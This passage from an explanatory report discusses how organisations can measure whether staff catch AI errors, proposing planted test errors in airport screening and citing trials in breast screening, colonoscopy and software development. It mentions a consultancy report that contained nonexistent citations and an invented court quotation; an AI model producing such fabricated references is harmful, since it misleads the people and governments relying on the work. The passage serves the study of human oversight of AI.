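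The test errors should be rare and resemble mistakes the software has actually made. If the software is wrong on five bags in 1,000 and the airport adds two test errors per 1,000, screeners will see seven wrong cues instead of five, a noticeable but tolerable increase. A checkpoint that handles 1,500 bags a day would collect about 100 tests in five weeks. If teams accepted 40 of those wrong cues, the true acceptance rate would probably be between about 30% and 50%.

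As in the laboratory, some of the packed bags should come with correct advice and some with none. Staff should agree to the programme in advance and know that managers will not see individual results. Those results would mean little anyway, because 100 tests spread over 20 screeners is only five each.

The mammography study by Evans and colleagues, which did not involve AI, shows that a hospital can hide planted cases in its ordinary work for months. Recording how often staff disagree with the AI would be less intrusive, and Sánchez proposes evaluating that rate as a safety indicator. The rate could fall because staff have stopped checking or because the AI has improved, so the hospital would still need some cases with known answers to tell which.

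### Evidence from real workplaces

The largest field trial had much more encouraging results than the mammography experiment. As Sánchez reports, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76).

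The trial did not report separately on the images the AI got wrong, so wrong prompts may still have misled some of the Swedish readers. But any harm they did was too small to cancel the benefit. A forecast that applied the laboratory's sharp drop in accuracy directly to Swedish clinics would have been far too pessimistic.

The field evidence of harm is weaker. In colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Such a drop would be expected if doctors came to depend on the AI, and no one-hour experiment could have detected it. A change in the patients or the season could also explain the drop.

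Workers' own accounts are poor evidence of how an AI affects them. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. A team that says it always catches the AI's mistakes may be just as wrong.

Individual cases are easier to find than trials. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that the consulting firm Deloitte would partly refund the Australian government for a A$440,000 report that cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the government had published the report. A professional team had the time, the means and a financial reason to check the references, but the false ones still appeared in the published report.

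That is enough to refute a claim that such errors happen only to students in laboratories, but it doesn't give an error rate, because nobody counts the reports from which a colleague deleted a false reference before publication. A case in which someone caught the AI's error wouldn't give a rate either, because the errors that nobody catches would be missing from the count.

Legal claims may eventually provide a larger record. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Daniel Sokol reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. A claim is only an allegation, and patients can't sue over an error they never learn about. A few hundred planted tests at one hospital would give a better estimate of how often wrong advice gets through than all of these claims would.
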